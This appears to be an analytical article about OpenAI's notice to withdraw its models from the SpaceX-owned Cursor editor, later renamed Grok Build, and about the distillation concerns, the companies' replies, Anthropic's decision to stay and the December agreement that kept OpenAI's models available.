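- Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms are similar.

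The Twitter example is the weaker one. The software vendor Beam AI describes that contract as a data licence worth roughly $2 million a year. Breaking it is some evidence of how Musk's companies treat agreements, but little evidence of what they would do with another company's model.

Musk's admission is much more relevant because it concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A developer can use distillation to copy some of a strong model's abilities without access to its files. IDC explained that Cursor could generate a large amount of output from OpenAI's models on debugging, code review and long programming tasks, which would be valuable for training Grok.

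IDC also noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. But Cursor had already supplied records of agents at work for training Grok 4.5. Many of those agents presumably ran on other companies' models, and it is not public whether Cursor removed those models' answers before supplying the records. OpenAI did not mention this in its notice, though it would have been a good reason to worry.

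OpenAI also gave a reason that had less to do with Musk. It wrote that as models become more capable, it has to answer for how customers use them. According to State of AI, OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. That possibility gives OpenAI more reason to consider who will be using the model.

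OpenAI also had a commercial interest in withdrawing its models. IDC argued that the withdrawal would strengthen OpenAI's Codex by removing a leading alternative for programmers who wanted OpenAI models. According to Beam AI, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux insisted that the decision was a matter of trust.

The treatment of API keys fits Sottiaux's explanation better. Programmers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys, which made it easier to avoid Codex. This arrangement also gave OpenAI a direct contract with each programmer, so the company could trace misuse more easily than when all requests came from Cursor's account. The protection is incomplete because the models' answers still pass through Cursor's harness.

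Judging by the contract, OpenAI may also have given notice to seek new terms from SpaceX. If it had let the cancellation window close, it would have lost its best means of demanding them. Giving notice with a distant "proposed" date let it keep the right to leave and gain 76 days for talks. This motive is a guess, but it fits what happened in November and December.

### The replies of Musk and Truell

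Musk answered on X within hours. He wrote "I couldn't care less", called Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, "untrustworthy", and repeated his accusation that they had stolen a nonprofit. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, a Reuters report by Shah and Kalia, mentions Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over the same accusation as context. A jury had rejected the suit earlier in the year because Musk filed it too late.

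The reply did not answer OpenAI's complaint, since it offered no assurance about distillation. Truell was more conciliatory. He said he was sorry about the announcement, recalled that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first users, and wrote that the two companies were discussing a solution. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure. Cursor's neutrality had always depended on this, because it could offer every model only if all the makers would sell to it.

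Truell added that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's "user traffic", in the wording of Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). This figure describes the models' share of usage, which can differ widely from the share of people who used them. For example, if 100 programmers each send 100 requests a week, and 25 of them send 20 of their requests to an OpenAI model, OpenAI receives 500 of 10,000 requests, or 5 per cent, but losing its models would affect a quarter of the programmers.

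It is also unclear what Truell counted as traffic, because he published no breakdown. A share of requests can differ greatly from a share of tokens, since one agent job may use as much text as hundreds of short questions. If he included the small predictions the editor makes while someone types, which need no OpenAI model, OpenAI's share of serious programming work was higher than 5 per cent. He had an obvious reason to choose a reassuring measure.

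The other 95 per cent was divided among models including Claude, Google's Gemini, Cursor's own Composer and Grok. State of AI calls Claude the most heavily used model family in Cursor but gives no percentage.

Even if the 5 per cent figure is right, it understates the possible damage, because customers who rarely use a model may still pay for the option to switch to it, especially when a new version overtakes the one they normally use. The ban on future models removed that option.

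### Why Anthropic stayed

Anthropic, by contrast, planned to increase the computing power for Claude in Cursor, its co-founder Tom Brown said a few hours after OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic could have made much the same case as OpenAI. Its terms forbid customers from building products that compete with its services, a restriction State of AI describes as broader than OpenAI's or Google's. Cursor's new owner sold both a rival model and a rival coding agent. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf the year before because a competitor might buy it.

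Brown did not explain the difference, but one likely reason is money. State of AI estimates that Anthropic would have given up several billion dollars a year in demand for Claude, though it does not show how it reached that figure. Cursor was taking in about $4.6 billion a year at the time, so the estimate implies that Cursor spent a large part of its revenue on Claude.

The other likely reason is that Anthropic has bought computing capacity from SpaceX since May, in an agreement it tied to higher usage limits for Claude Code. Dropping Cursor would have risked a quarrel with a company whose chips it needed. IDC also thought this explanation plausible, but both inferences rest on the same public deal, without evidence from inside Anthropic, so IDC's agreement adds little support.

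If they are right, SpaceX's ownership endangered one of Cursor's supply contracts but helped protect the one with Anthropic. An independent Cursor would have had no computing power to rent to Anthropic. But it would also have needed that protection less, since Kaplan said in 2025 that Anthropic did not see Cursor as a competitor and expected to work with it for a long time.

Brown's pledge was good news for customers, but it was not a contract with them, and it specified no quantity or duration. It also left Cursor more dependent on Anthropic, as IDC observed, and a supplier with fewer rivals can usually demand better terms. Truell therefore had good reason to keep negotiating with OpenAI, whatever Musk thought of it.

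### The extension and the new agreement

OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access beyond 12 November, and neither company seems to have announced a new end date. SpaceXSI renamed the editor during this extension. When it promised on 30 November that third-party models would stay, OpenAI, one of the main suppliers, had not yet publicly agreed to stay permanently.

The agreement came on Wednesday 2 December, when OpenAI wrote on X that it would keep its models in Grok Build and bring Astra to more developers and businesses. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces the post and notes that Grok Build had published its own announcement minutes earlier.

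| Period in 2026 | OpenAI's models in the editor |
|---|---|
| Until 28 August | Supplied under the original contract |
| 28 August to 12 November | Existing models only, according to OpenAI's notice |
| 12 November to 2 December | Access under a temporary extension |
| From 2 December | The GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2 |

OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs, and that the company is improving its own safeguards. The mention of outputs suggests distillation was a main subject of the talks. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that the companies disclosed no financial terms.

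The companies did not describe the protections either. A contract could forbid SpaceXSI to train Grok on answers from OpenAI's models, but xAI had already broken such a rule. A technical barrier would be harder to ignore. For example, SpaceXSI could keep OpenAI's answers out of records its model developers can access, and OpenAI could watch for request patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams, so the agreement probably involves more than new promises. Without the details, outsiders cannot judge whether it would stop an owner determined to train on OpenAI's answers.

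The takeover did put Cursor's supply of models at risk, as critics had warned. The change of ownership allowed OpenAI to cancel, and the reasons OpenAI gave were mostly about the new owner. However, three and a half months after the deal closed, the editor offers OpenAI's newest models as well as Anthropic's and Google's, so the critics who expected only Composer and Grok to remain have so far been wrong.

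The new name seems to have made no difference to OpenAI, which gave notice while the editor was called Cursor and returned two days after it became Grok Build. Such an agreement can hardly be negotiated that quickly, so the talks must have been well advanced before the renaming, and OpenAI may already have known about the new name. It did not object to its models appearing in a product with a competitor's brand.

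Neither company has said when the new arrangement ends or how much notice either must give. Grok Build wrote that it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models", a commitment it could still meet if one supplier left. Its customers therefore have good reason to follow State of AI's advice to companies, which is to ask every vendor which models it guarantees by contract, which it merely offers, and whether its suppliers must give it as much notice as it gives its own customers.

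### Prices, defaults and placement

An editor can offer a rival's model and still favor its owner's by making that one the default. If 70 of 100 users never change the default, its maker has 70 users before anyone compares results. Model makers know how much defaults matter. *The Power of Defaults* (Palazzolo, The Information) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google court the developers of apps such as Cursor.

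Pricing is the clearest evidence of unequal treatment, since the October subscription includes usage of Grok and Composer but not of rival models. Neither company announced a change to this on 2 December, so a new Premium subscriber can now select Astra but has to pay for each use.

Cursor had favoured its own model before SpaceX owned it. For one weekend in May, it cut the price of Composer by 90 per cent for people who used the model through its software kit (Randomblock1, 2026, *Use Cursor Composer 2.5 Anywhere With an OpenAI-Compatible API*). The October prices are permanent and extend the advantage to Grok.

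There is less evidence about defaults. The automatic mode draws on the customer's allowance whichever model it picks, but SpaceXSI has to pay another company for Claude and only its own running costs for Grok. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer Grok even when the customer pays the same. The forum users who suspected this in the summer could not prove it, and SpaceXSI has not published how often the automatic mode picks each model.

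In August, tbreak described Grok 4.6 as a "first-party option" in Cursor. SpaceX can adapt Grok and the harness to each other, which matters more than the label. Outside suppliers have less influence on how the harness presents files and tools to their models.

This kind of advantage is hard to distinguish from neglect. If Astra performed worse in Grok Build than in Codex, the cause might be OpenAI's good work on Codex or SpaceXSI's lack of effort with a competitor's model. Repeated tests of the same model in both harnesses would help, particularly if the gap grew after each update of Grok Build. Outsiders can also use Truell's 5 per cent as a point of comparison. Now that OpenAI's best models are back, their share should rise if programmers had been avoiding the older ones. If it doesn't, the reason could be the extra charge or a preference for Claude or Grok.
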